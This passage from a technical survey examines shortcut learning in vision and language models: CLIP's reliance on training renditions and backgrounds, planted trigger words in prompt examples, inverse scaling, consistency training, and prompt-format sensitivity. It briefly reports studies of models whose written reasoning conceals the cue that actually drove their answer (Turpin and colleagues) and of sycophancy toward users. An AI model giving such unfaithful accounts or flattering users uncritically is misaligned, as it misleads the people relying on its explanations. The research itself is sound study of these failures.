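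To measure how much this mattered, they combined ImageNet with a version of LAION that had fewer duplicates, about 201 million images in total. For each test sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet and dropped every LAION image that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million images and left the training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on sketches, down from 50.2% but still about 30 points above the trend. They concluded that close similarity between training and test images is not the main source of CLIP's robustness.

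However, their method removed only the closest matches, so a sketch of a dog might be gone while sketches of cats and houses remained. After two years of debate, researchers had still not tested whether CLIP could recognise drawings without having seen any. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove all drawings, paintings and similar renditions. They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images and trained classifiers to separate renditions from natural images. By their count, at least 6.4% of the images in the earlier pruned dataset were renditions.

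They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images and compared it with CLIP models trained on other selections of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photos and renditions.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
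| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing the renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half without reducing accuracy on natural images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photos alone would close the gap. The classifier that selected natural images was about 98% precise, so some renditions may have remained in the training data, which would make the 17.8% slightly too high.

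Sketches are an out-of-support shift for a model trained on ImageNet, but much less so for CLIP. Most of CLIP's advantage on them comes from training on similar images, and the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. Natural images did help somewhat, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. The criticism also doesn't extend to every shift, because the model trained only on natural images kept the usual effective robustness of LAION-trained CLIP models on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

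### CounterAnimal

Sketches change the style of an image, so a model can fail on them without using any shortcut. Researchers also designed the sketch benchmarks around ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal to test for shortcuts that CLIP learns from web data.

They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photos per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and discarded unclear or mislabelled ones. They labelled each photo by its background, such as snow, grass or water. Then they ran a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photos with the background on which CLIP did best in the common group and photos with the background on which it did worst in the counter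 group. The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 common and 5,926 counter photos. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

The researchers chose the common and counter groups by accuracy rather than by frequency. They checked the frequencies afterwards by searching a larger LAION collection for each animal and counting the backgrounds in the top 100 images. The common background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals listed. The Arctic fox was an exception, with 23 images on snow, its common background, and 26 on grass, its counter background.

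#### Size, quantity and quality

Every fully trained CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the counter photos. In the table, B, L and bigG are model sizes from smallest to largest, and DataComp is a web collection with stricter filtering than LAION. The last column gives the gap after the probit transform.

| Model | Training data | Common | Counter | Gap (points) | Gap (probits) |
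|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 0.56 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 0.49 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 0.53 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.42 |
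| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce the gap, while more data of the same kind has little effect. Five times as much LAION data narrowed it by only 1 to 2 points. Moving from B/16 to bigG on the same data halved it, and switching from LAION-2B to DataComp, which has about half as many images, narrowed it by 4 to 7 points. They report that these conclusions also hold for effective robustness.

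The order is the same in the probit column but the effects are smaller, so much of the apparent improvement comes from better general accuracy. For CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data, the gap narrowed from 16.5 points for B/16 to 15.1 for L/14, but widened from 0.45 to 0.52 in probits. The benefit of size may therefore depend on the training data. The evidence for the claim about data quantity also comes mainly from LAION. With DataComp, a B/16 model trained on a 140-million-image subset had a gap of 21.7 points, compared with 16.1 for one trained on the full set, but the model trained on the full set was also much more accurate.

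#### Are ImageNet models more robust?

The classifier trained on ImageNet has a smaller gap than the CLIP models of the same size. The project website, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, describes models trained on ImageNet as more robust than CLIP. But the researchers chose the photos using CLIP's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage.

To test for this, Wang and colleagues split the photos again using the errors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The gap for the ImageNet ViT-B/16 rose from 10.0 to 18.4 points, while the gap for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size barely changed, from 16.5 to 17.1, so the ranking of the two models reversed. The ResNet-50 had one of the largest gaps, at 27.7 points. Neither split can show which kind of model relies less on backgrounds in general.

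The researchers see this as evidence that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious features. That is probably true in part, but the overlap may be considerable. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images where a class's usual spurious features were strong or weak. The models tended to lose the most accuracy on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models.

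Selection also inflated the gap for the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used to choose the photos. That model lost 30.2 points with the prompt used for selection and 23.5 with a set of 80 standard prompts. Its result is therefore a poor estimate of how much CLIP models usually lose, and the researchers exclude it when they compare sizes and datasets.

#### What the training objective allows

Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified CLIP with linear networks will associate a caption with the background if the two are strongly correlated and the background signal is strong enough. They tested this with images of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In 80% of the training images, the background colour was specific to the object's class. In the test images, each object appeared on colours associated with other classes.

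Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 fell only from 73.1% to 71.2% when the background colours changed. After fine-tuning with the contrastive loss, it scored 97.9% on images like the training images and 21.0% on those with changed colours. When the captions named the background colour, the score on the changed images dropped to 1.7%, about the same as the 1.3% after ordinary supervised training. Language supervision did little to prevent reliance on the spurious feature, even when the captions described it.

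This agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning data can introduce a bias that pretraining doesn't prevent. The bias can appear even without full fine-tuning. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, fitting only a new final layer to ImageNet, with the image network fixed, significantly lowered CLIP's effective robustness to spurious features.

### Is it the background?

CounterAnimal compares photos of different individual animals, so the groups may differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may be partly turned away or farther from the camera. Wang and colleagues removed photos in which other objects hid the animal or the animal was too small, but they didn't match the groups for pose or viewpoint.

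*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with OCCAM, a method that isolates the object from its background. With the background removed, the gap stayed above 5% for every CLIP model and hardly changed for two strong ones, at about 10% and 6%. The paper concludes that background cues can't be the only cause of the original gaps for these models. The result doesn't rule out some reliance on backgrounds, especially in the other models, and cutting out an animal also produces an unusual image. Still, if background were the main cause, it would be hard to explain why removing it barely changed the gap in the two strong models.

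*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's apparent size and confusion between similar species. Its method groups related pixels, masks one group at a time and measures how CLIP's prediction changes. The paper introduces COVAR, a benchmark that varies these factors for each kind of object, and uses it to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit the third explanation. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had a gap of 15.1 points when only its first choice counted, but 2.9 points when the right animal could be anywhere in its top five. Its top five included the right animal for 93.2% of the counter photos. When the researchers limited the choices to the 20 most easily confused classes, the gap was still 14.3 points. The background could still play a role, however, because when two birds look nearly alike, their habitat could decide which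 name the model picks.

Waterbirds avoids most of these problems by pasting the same animals onto different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The lowest figure is far better than the worst-group accuracy of Pham and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but the background clearly affected CLIP's accuracy. The pasted images look artificial, which could also make birds on mismatched backgrounds harder to recognise.

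*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to image backgrounds. On photos of loggerhead turtles, accuracy fell by 54 points for CLIP ViT-B/32, 74 for a ResNet-50 and 31 for a standard ViT-B/32. This is only one class, and the noise may have lowered accuracy partly because it was unfamiliar, not only because it removed useful information. Still, the result doesn't suggest that CLIP ignores backgrounds.

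A weaker version of the original claim therefore still holds. CLIP models do worse on some animals in unusual settings, the drop is smaller for the best models, and backgrounds probably cause part of it. The size of the CounterAnimal gap does not measure how much a model relies on backgrounds, though researchers still treat it as evidence of this reliance. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering image representations, repeats the original explanation.

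Models can also learn shortcuts other than backgrounds from web data. *From What to How* (2025) examined CLIP's internal components and found more than 220 cases in which they responded to the wrong thing. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from text printed in the image. CLIP resisted spurious visual correlations better than ordinary linear classifiers, but did significantly worse with ambiguous words and printed text. Larger versions did better overall. Learning from captions seems to have reduced some errors while adding others that a classifier without a text network is less likely to make.

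### Multimodal chat models

Many chat models that accept images connect a vision network like CLIP's to a language model. Wang and colleagues tested two early ones, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. To limit computation, they gave the models 20 possible answers for each animal.

| Model | Common | Counter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0 | 39.7 | 8.3 |
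| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1 | 30.1 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 14.3 |

The chat models had smaller gaps, but they got far fewer photos right. LLaVA lost about a quarter of its correct answers on the counter photos, while MiniGPT-4 and CLIP each lost about a sixth. The comparison is too crude to show whether adding a language model reduces reliance on backgrounds. Both chat models are several generations old, and there appear to be no published CounterAnimal results for the leading multimodal systems of 2026.

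SpurLens, a method from 2025, automatically looks for spurious visual cues in chat models. A language model suggests objects that often appear together, and an object detector finds images with and without them. Tests with SpurLens showed that models were worse at recognising an object when its usual companions were missing, and more likely to report an object that wasn't there when those companions were present.

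A model can also rely on learned facts about the object itself. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested chat models on altered pictures, including animals with an extra leg, and found that the models often miscounted the legs. The spurious feature is the animal's species, and the shortcut is to give its usual number of legs instead of counting. Language models in inference tests similarly answered from memorized facts instead of the premise. The leg-count shortcut may be harder to correct with more data than a background shortcut, because ordinary photos include plenty of polar bears on grass but almost no animals with an extra leg.

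## Planted cues in the examples of a prompt

The solved examples in a prompt can also teach a model a shortcut. Suppose someone asks a language model to label film reviews and gives it four solved examples, with the word "water" at the end of each positive one:

- A warm and funny film. water (positive)
- The plot drags for two hours. (negative)
- I would happily see it again. water (positive)
- None of the jokes work. (negative)

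The model then has to label "A dull and lifeless sequel. water". The review is negative, but every example that ended in "water" was positive. A model that answers "positive" has followed the planted word, or trigger, instead of the meaning. Because researchers plant the trigger, they can test the same model with and without it, which is rarely possible with a cue from the training data.

### Trigger words and model size

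Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, ran this experiment on two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film and product reviews and detecting offensive posts. Each prompt had four examples, and the trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." The paper gives the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another. In the test, the researchers added the trigger only to texts whose label was the opposite of the one paired with it in the prompt.

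With the word as trigger, the larger GPT-2's accuracy on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was following the trigger, not just confused by it. Two controls support this. Triggers in the prompt alone changed accuracy by less than 5 points in nearly every case, and triggers in the test texts alone changed it by less than 4.

Tang and colleagues also tested information extraction, such as finding the name of a film's director in a sentence. They put a symbol like "##" around the director's name in the prompt and around an actor's name in the test. The table shows results for OPT averaged over the four classification datasets, except in the last column, which averages over two extraction datasets and two kinds of trigger.

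| Model | Ordinary accuracy, classification | Drop with trigger word | Drop with trigger sentence | Drop in extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 | 9.2 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 | 8.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 | 4.4 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 | 5.5 |

The paper concludes that larger models follow triggers more, in both classification and extraction. These averages only partly support that conclusion. With the trigger word, the increase comes almost entirely from the 13B model. With the sentence, the drop is nearly the same at every size, and in extraction it is smaller for the two larger models. The two GPT-2 models differ much more, with average drops of 1.0 and 33.7 points for the trigger word. However, the smaller one scored only 50% to 52% on the ordinary tests, so it had apparently learned neither rule from the prompt.

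The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless cites this experiment among several that found larger models more prone to shortcuts. It also repeats a plausible explanation from earlier work, that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt. A model with that ability would pick up useless links as well as useful ones.

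The form of the trigger mattered less than its position. Rare words, common words, letters and symbols mostly had similar effects. The drop was largest when the trigger came at the end of the text and smallest when its position varied at random, and repeating the trigger increased the drop. Shakespearean or biblical style also worked as a trigger, which is a more realistic case because someone could easily take all the positive examples from one source and all the negative ones from another. Choosing the examples that gave the best accuracy on ordinary data did not protect the models.

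### Misleading examples in the Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 submissions. The paper measures scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, which grows with parameters and data. Two of the winning tasks use correctly labelled but misleading examples.

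In Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and says whether taking it was the right decision. The prompt has ten solved examples. In each one, the person either takes a good bet and wins or takes a bad bet and loses, so the answer is the same whether the model judges the bet or only checks if it paid off. In the test questions, those two methods give different answers. For example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he wins. On average, he would lose $46.70, so the correct answer is no.

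Small models guessed, while models trained with more than about 10²² operations scored below chance, which suggests that they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome. McKenzie and colleagues propose that small models can neither judge by outcome nor calculate the expected value, and that larger ones can judge by outcome because it is easier. On this account, an even larger model might learn to calculate the expected value, and GPT-4 did perform well on the task.

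Repetitive Algebra is harder to interpret. The prompt gives nine equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, and then asks for the solution to another whose answer is 39. Copying the most common answer scores 100%, while copying the most recent one scores 0%, so a small model can outscore a large one without solving any equations. Accuracy fell for some model families and rose for others, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

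In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on all 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, accuracy on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell and then rose again. Accuracy on Repetitive Algebra, the other task with misleading examples, rose throughout. Accuracy on the remaining four tasks still fell with scale. Wei and colleagues warn that a rising curve doesn't mean a model has solved the task, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

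*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that most of the models it tested scored almost perfectly on both tasks, however long they reasoned. The questions had been public for years by then, so memorisation may have helped.

The upturn also limits what the OPT results can show, because Tang and colleagues tested nothing larger than OPT-13B, and trigger following might also decline at greater scale. The 175-billion-parameter OPT took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. If every size saw the same amount of text, OPT-13B took about 2 × 10²², which is close to where models began to fall below chance on Hindsight Neglect.

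### Flipped labels and a theory of distraction

Researchers can also make the examples contradict what a model learned in pretraining, for example by labelling bad reviews "positive" and good ones "negative". Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models were more likely to follow such labels, while smaller ones kept to the labels' usual meanings. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave 16 examples in each prompt and reversed a growing share of the labels, but scored the answers by the usual meanings. The larger models were more accurate when no labels were reversed but lost more accuracy as the share grew, while the small models' accuracy stayed roughly flat.

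By this score, a model that learns the reversed rule perfectly gets 0%. If all 16 labels are reversed, the examples consistently use "positive" for bad reviews, and a model that does the same has learned from the prompt. The small models seem robust because they ignored the examples. Ignoring them is better only if the reversed labels are mistakes, which is more plausible when just a few of the 16 are reversed.

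Shi and colleagues offer a theory of the difference, in which larger models take in more features of the input, including useless ones. In the simpler of two settings, a one-layer attention network learns linear regression from the examples in a prompt. The researchers limit the rank of its attention matrix to r, as a stand-in for model size. They prove that the best network of rank r uses the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the others. Suppose that these directions already contain everything the label depends on. A larger network of rank r′ then has a higher squared error, by approximately

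(r′ − r)/M · (S + σ²)

Here M is the number of examples in the prompt, S is the variance of the true labels, and σ² is the variance of any noise added to them. The larger network also has to estimate the effect of each extra direction from the M examples, and these estimates are noisy. With eight extra directions, 16 examples and no label noise, the added error is half of S. If σ² equals S, the added error doubles. With 160 examples instead of 16, the added error is a tenth as large.

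In the second setting, the label depends on a pair of hidden features, and the number of attention heads represents model size. A model that covers only the two important features out of eight takes in half as much noise as one that covers all eight.

The theory can account for gains from scale as well as losses, since a larger model does better whenever the extra features matter for the task. That could explain the upturn on Hindsight Neglect, where a model must use the probabilities as well as the outcome. It explains trigger following less directly, because the noise in the theorems is unrelated to the labels, whereas a trigger matches the label in every example that contains it. A model that covers more features may be more likely to detect the trigger, but the theorems don't address how much weight the model should then give it.

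### When a cue is reasonable evidence

Calling these errors shortcuts assumes that the model should have used the meaning of the text. In the main trigger experiment, the trigger and the meaning both predict every label in the prompt. A person who saw "This is a shortcut." after every text of one class could reasonably take it for a deliberate signal. With arbitrary labels, like the "1" and "0" that Si and colleagues used, an answer based on the trigger would be hard to call wrong. It would be easier to call wrong with labels such as "positive" and "negative", which indicate what the task is.

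Another of Tang and colleagues' tests is harder to explain as sound inference. When they put the trigger in only one of eight examples, accuracy fell more than when half of the examples contained it. One match should be weaker evidence than four. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives something that has happened in all n trials so far a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening again, which is 67% after one match and 83% after four. The examples of the same class without the trigger also showed that the label didn't depend on it. A model that made sound inferences from these examples would have followed the single trigger less.

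Part of the objection also doesn't apply to Hindsight Neglect, because its questions are explicitly about whether the decision was right. Crowd workers agreed with the intended answers on every example in a sample of at least 50, although people sometimes judge decisions by their results.

Multiple-choice questions about facts are a clearer case, since their answers don't depend on the examples. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged the options in the solved examples so that the correct one was always (A). Models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and their written reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern. Reasoning that leaves out the pattern gives the reader a false account of why the model chose its answer, even if an unsure student might sensibly guess (A) after noticing a long run of (A)s.

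The cleanest designs therefore include counterexamples in the prompt or ask questions whose answers don't depend on the prompt. Researchers can first ask questions of the second kind without the cue. If the model answers one correctly but switches to a wrong option when the cue is added, the cue has overridden an answer the model could already give.

### Training models to ignore cues

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses this check on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The main cue is a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". Another cue, similar to the planted triggers, is a square that marks the answer in every solved example and then marks a wrong option in the test question.

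Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Gupta and colleagues compare four versions. BCT fine-tunes the model on prompts with the cue, using the answers it gave without the cue as targets. ACT makes the model's internal activations similar in the two cases, and AttCT does the same for its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model pick the suggested option equally often with and without the cue. All four used only suggested answers as cues in training. The table shows what percentage of answers that were correct without a cue changed when a cue for a wrong option was added.

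| Training | Gemma, suggestion | Gemma, square | Llama, suggestion | Llama, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 28.4 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 43.8 | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 42.7 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| RMCT | 9.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 21.1 |

Every method made the models follow suggestions less, but this benefit often did not carry over to the squares. Only three of the eight changes for squares are statistically distinguishable from zero: BCT and RMCT on Gemma, and ACT on Llama. After RMCT, Gemma also answered D to about half of the questions without a cue, which makes it seem more resistant to cues for other letters. The Llama figures for squares are uncertain because the model often answered the solved examples again before the test question. The rate before training ranges from 6.5% to 53.9%, depending on how the researchers score those outputs.

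The models also learned to ignore correct suggestions. To measure this, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, then suggested either the correct option or another wrong one. Before BCT, Gemma followed 62% of the correct suggestions and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 6% and 5%. Llama's rates fell from 58% and 56% to 5% for both after RMCT. The other combinations showed the same pattern, although some drops were smaller.

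The paper fairly describes this result as a failure to teach models which cues deserve trust, but the models had hardly distinguished correct suggestions from wrong ones before the training either. To tell them apart, a model would need some knowledge of its own about the options, and it had answered these questions wrongly. It was reasonable for the models to learn to ignore suggestions, because only 239 of the 1,213 in the training data (20%) named the correct option, less than the 25% expected from choosing at random among four options.

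Two versions of BCT changed the targets to take account of whether the suggestion was right, but both mostly weakened the training's effect on correct and wrong suggestions alike. A different objective may work better. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Qian Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half the time, and rewarded correct answers whether the cue was right or wrong. Their models continued to perform well when the cue was right.

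The effect of consistency training also depended on where the cue appeared. When all the training suggestions came before the question, ACT removed 92.5% of Llama's switches to the wrong option for suggestions in that position, but only 7.1% for suggestions at the very end of the prompt. BCT training with suggestions in four positions was effective at the end too, although on Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the start. Both models are small by 2026 standards and answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may respond differently.

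## Prompt formatting and the order of options

A planted cue at least predicts the label within the prompt. Other features of a prompt predict nothing. Here is the same prompt, with one solved example, in two formats:

```
Review: None of the jokes work.
Label: negative
Review: I would happily see it again.
Label:
```

```
REVIEW - None of the jokes work. || LABEL - negative
REVIEW - I would happily see it again. || LABEL -
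```

The prompts differ only in separators, casing and spacing. Both reviews have the same format, so it carries no information about the label, and changing it shouldn't change the answer. If it does, the model probably learned to respond to formats in earlier training. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, argue that small differences in style often accompany differences between writers, so a model can learn to associate style with different responses. These learned associations may matter more in practice than cues that predict labels, which Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, in *Mind the instructions*, found to be only a minor problem for prompted models.

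### FormatSpread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a tool for measuring the effect of prompt formatting. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. It can change the separators, the spacing between fields, the casing of the descriptors and the numbering of options, for example from "(A)" to "I.". Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors. The researchers excluded unnatural combinations of spaces and separators.

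In the main experiments, they sampled ten equivalent formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the solved examples and their order fixed, and calculated the spread in accuracy:

spread = maxᵢ acc(pᵢ) − minᵢ acc(pᵢ)

Here acc(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ. A sample of ten formats can easily miss the best and worst ones, but testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread therefore does more of its testing on the formats most likely to be the best or worst. If a format has Sᵢ correct answers out of Nᵢ so far, the tool represents its unknown accuracy by the distribution Beta(α + Sᵢ, β + Nᵢ − Sᵢ), where α and β encode a starting guess. It draws one value from each format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on another batch of questions, and updates the counts. After using half of its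 allotted answers, it switches to the lowest draws to find the worst format. With 51,200 answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points for testing all the formats equally.

Across models and numbers of examples, the median spread in accuracy over ten formats was 7.5 points, and several tasks had spreads above 70. One task was to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the format with colons had pushed the model towards wrong answers. In another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

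Sclar and colleagues still found large spreads across sizes of Llama 2, with added examples, and with an instruction-tuned version of Falcon. With 320 formats and one example, Llama-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points. That figure isn't comparable with the 7.5 above, because the spread tends to grow as more formats are tested. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of only 6.4 points over 320 formats, even though the researchers scored it by exact matching, which usually produced larger spreads. It was apparently much less sensitive than the open models, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

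No format was universally good. When one format beat another on Llama-2-7B, it also beat it on Llama-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing models using a single format is therefore risky. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points, there was a 14% chance that a different format would put the other model ahead by at least 2 points.

### The order of examples and options

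FormatSpread held the order of the examples fixed because order has its own effect. Sadrieh's (2026) master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that traces part of this effect to recency bias, a preference for labels that appear near the end of the prompt. If two positive reviews come before two negative ones, a model with this bias labels too many new reviews negative. Reversing the examples shifts its answers the other way. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replace the new review with text that gives the model nothing to classify, such as "N/A", and measure which label it prefers. They then adjust its later predictions to remove that preference.

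The order of multiple-choice options causes a similar problem. Sadrieh also describes a method by Zheng and colleagues, which reorders the options in a few questions to estimate how biased a model's predictions are towards particular option labels, then removes that bias. The bias could have a large effect on a benchmark score. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly in any order and picks (A) for the rest would score between 60% and 100%, depending on how often (A) is correct for those questions.

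### Does sensitivity fall with size?

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that prompt sensitivity falls steadily with size within model families. Sadrieh writes that it does not vanish with scale, citing Cao and colleagues, among others. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) conclude that size alone doesn't explain prompt sensitivity. These studies and Kunievsky and Evans's work changed different parts of the prompt and measured different outcomes.

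| Study | Models | What changed in the prompt | Measure | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 50 open models from six families | Mainly casing and separators | Changes in how words combine inside the model | Less sensitive within families |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-2-chat, 7B to 70B | Equivalent prompts | Standard deviation of performance | Slightly more sensitive |
| Huang and colleagues | Nine open models, 3B to 70B | Social cues, such as asking for reassurance | Changes in whether the model sides with the user | 70B least sensitive, wide variation from 7B to 14B |
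| Kunievsky and Evans | Five Llama and Gemma models | Paraphrases | Share of variation in answers due to wording | More sensitive to wording |

Qin and colleagues worked mainly with two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and MMLU. They hid different combinations of words in each question and recorded v, the log odds that the model gave to the correct answer. For two words a and b, the interaction is

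I = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

This is what the two words contribute together beyond their separate effects. Longer combinations follow the same principle. The researchers measured how much each important interaction changed between two prompt formats:

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2)

An interaction scores 0 if it stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. An interaction that shrinks to a quarter of its size scores 1.2, so even the most stable model's interactions changed considerably. Most of the important interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. The score correlates with how consistently models answer, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a smaller spread in accuracy.

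Almost all the instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions. For most models, adding the first solved example reduced sensitivity the most, and further examples helped less. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the FormatSpread results, because Sclar and colleagues compared one example with five and never tested prompts without any. Qin and colleagues also found higher sensitivity in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each input, even among models with similar numbers of active parameters. Comparing total size across architectures can therefore be misleading.

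Sadrieh's statement about scale summarises earlier research. In the Llama-2-chat results, the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model, and the 70B model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Performance also rose with size, which may explain part of the increase, because a model that does badly on every prompt has less room to vary. Sensitivity can fall with size in most model families and still remain well above zero.

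Huang and colleagues presented the same situation in eight versions and measured how often a model's sycophancy, its tendency to side with the user uncritically, differed between two versions. One version added a request for reassurance, and another told the model to judge independently. A model can therefore score as more sensitive by correctly following the second instruction. Huang and colleagues call their analysis of size exploratory, and only one of their nine models had more than 14 billion parameters. The study also tested sycophancy rather than formatting, so it provides little evidence about whether larger models ignore details such as colons and capitals.

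Kunievsky and Evans made paraphrases by translating prompts through several languages and back into English. They then measured what share of the variation in a model's answers came from differences in what the user wanted, from differences in wording, and from randomness that remained when the prompt stayed the same. In the larger models, what the user wanted usually accounted for a larger share, though the gains were uneven and often modest. Wording accounted for a larger share too. Both shares can rise if the answers become less random, so a larger model can understand requests better and still respond more to their phrasing.

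For formatting alone, the study by Qin and colleagues is the most relevant and covers by far the most models. It gives good reason to expect a larger model in the same family to be less sensitive to formatting, but not to expect the sensitivity to disappear.

### How much comes from the scoring?

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Other methods search the written answer for an expected string. Either can miss a correct answer that the model would have expressed differently, and changing the template can make such errors more likely.

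Hua and colleagues instead had another language model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent, and their average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the maths benchmark MATH, where the usual method already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable under both methods.

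The FormatSpread results support part of this objection. In the stereotype task, the format without colons scored 78 points higher when Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the valid options. When they required the output to begin with the correct answer, the format with colons scored higher, by 61.2% to 33.2%. Because the result reverses with the scoring method, it can't purely reflect what the model knows. The choice of format still affects anyone who uses one of these methods in a real system, for example to sort messages automatically.

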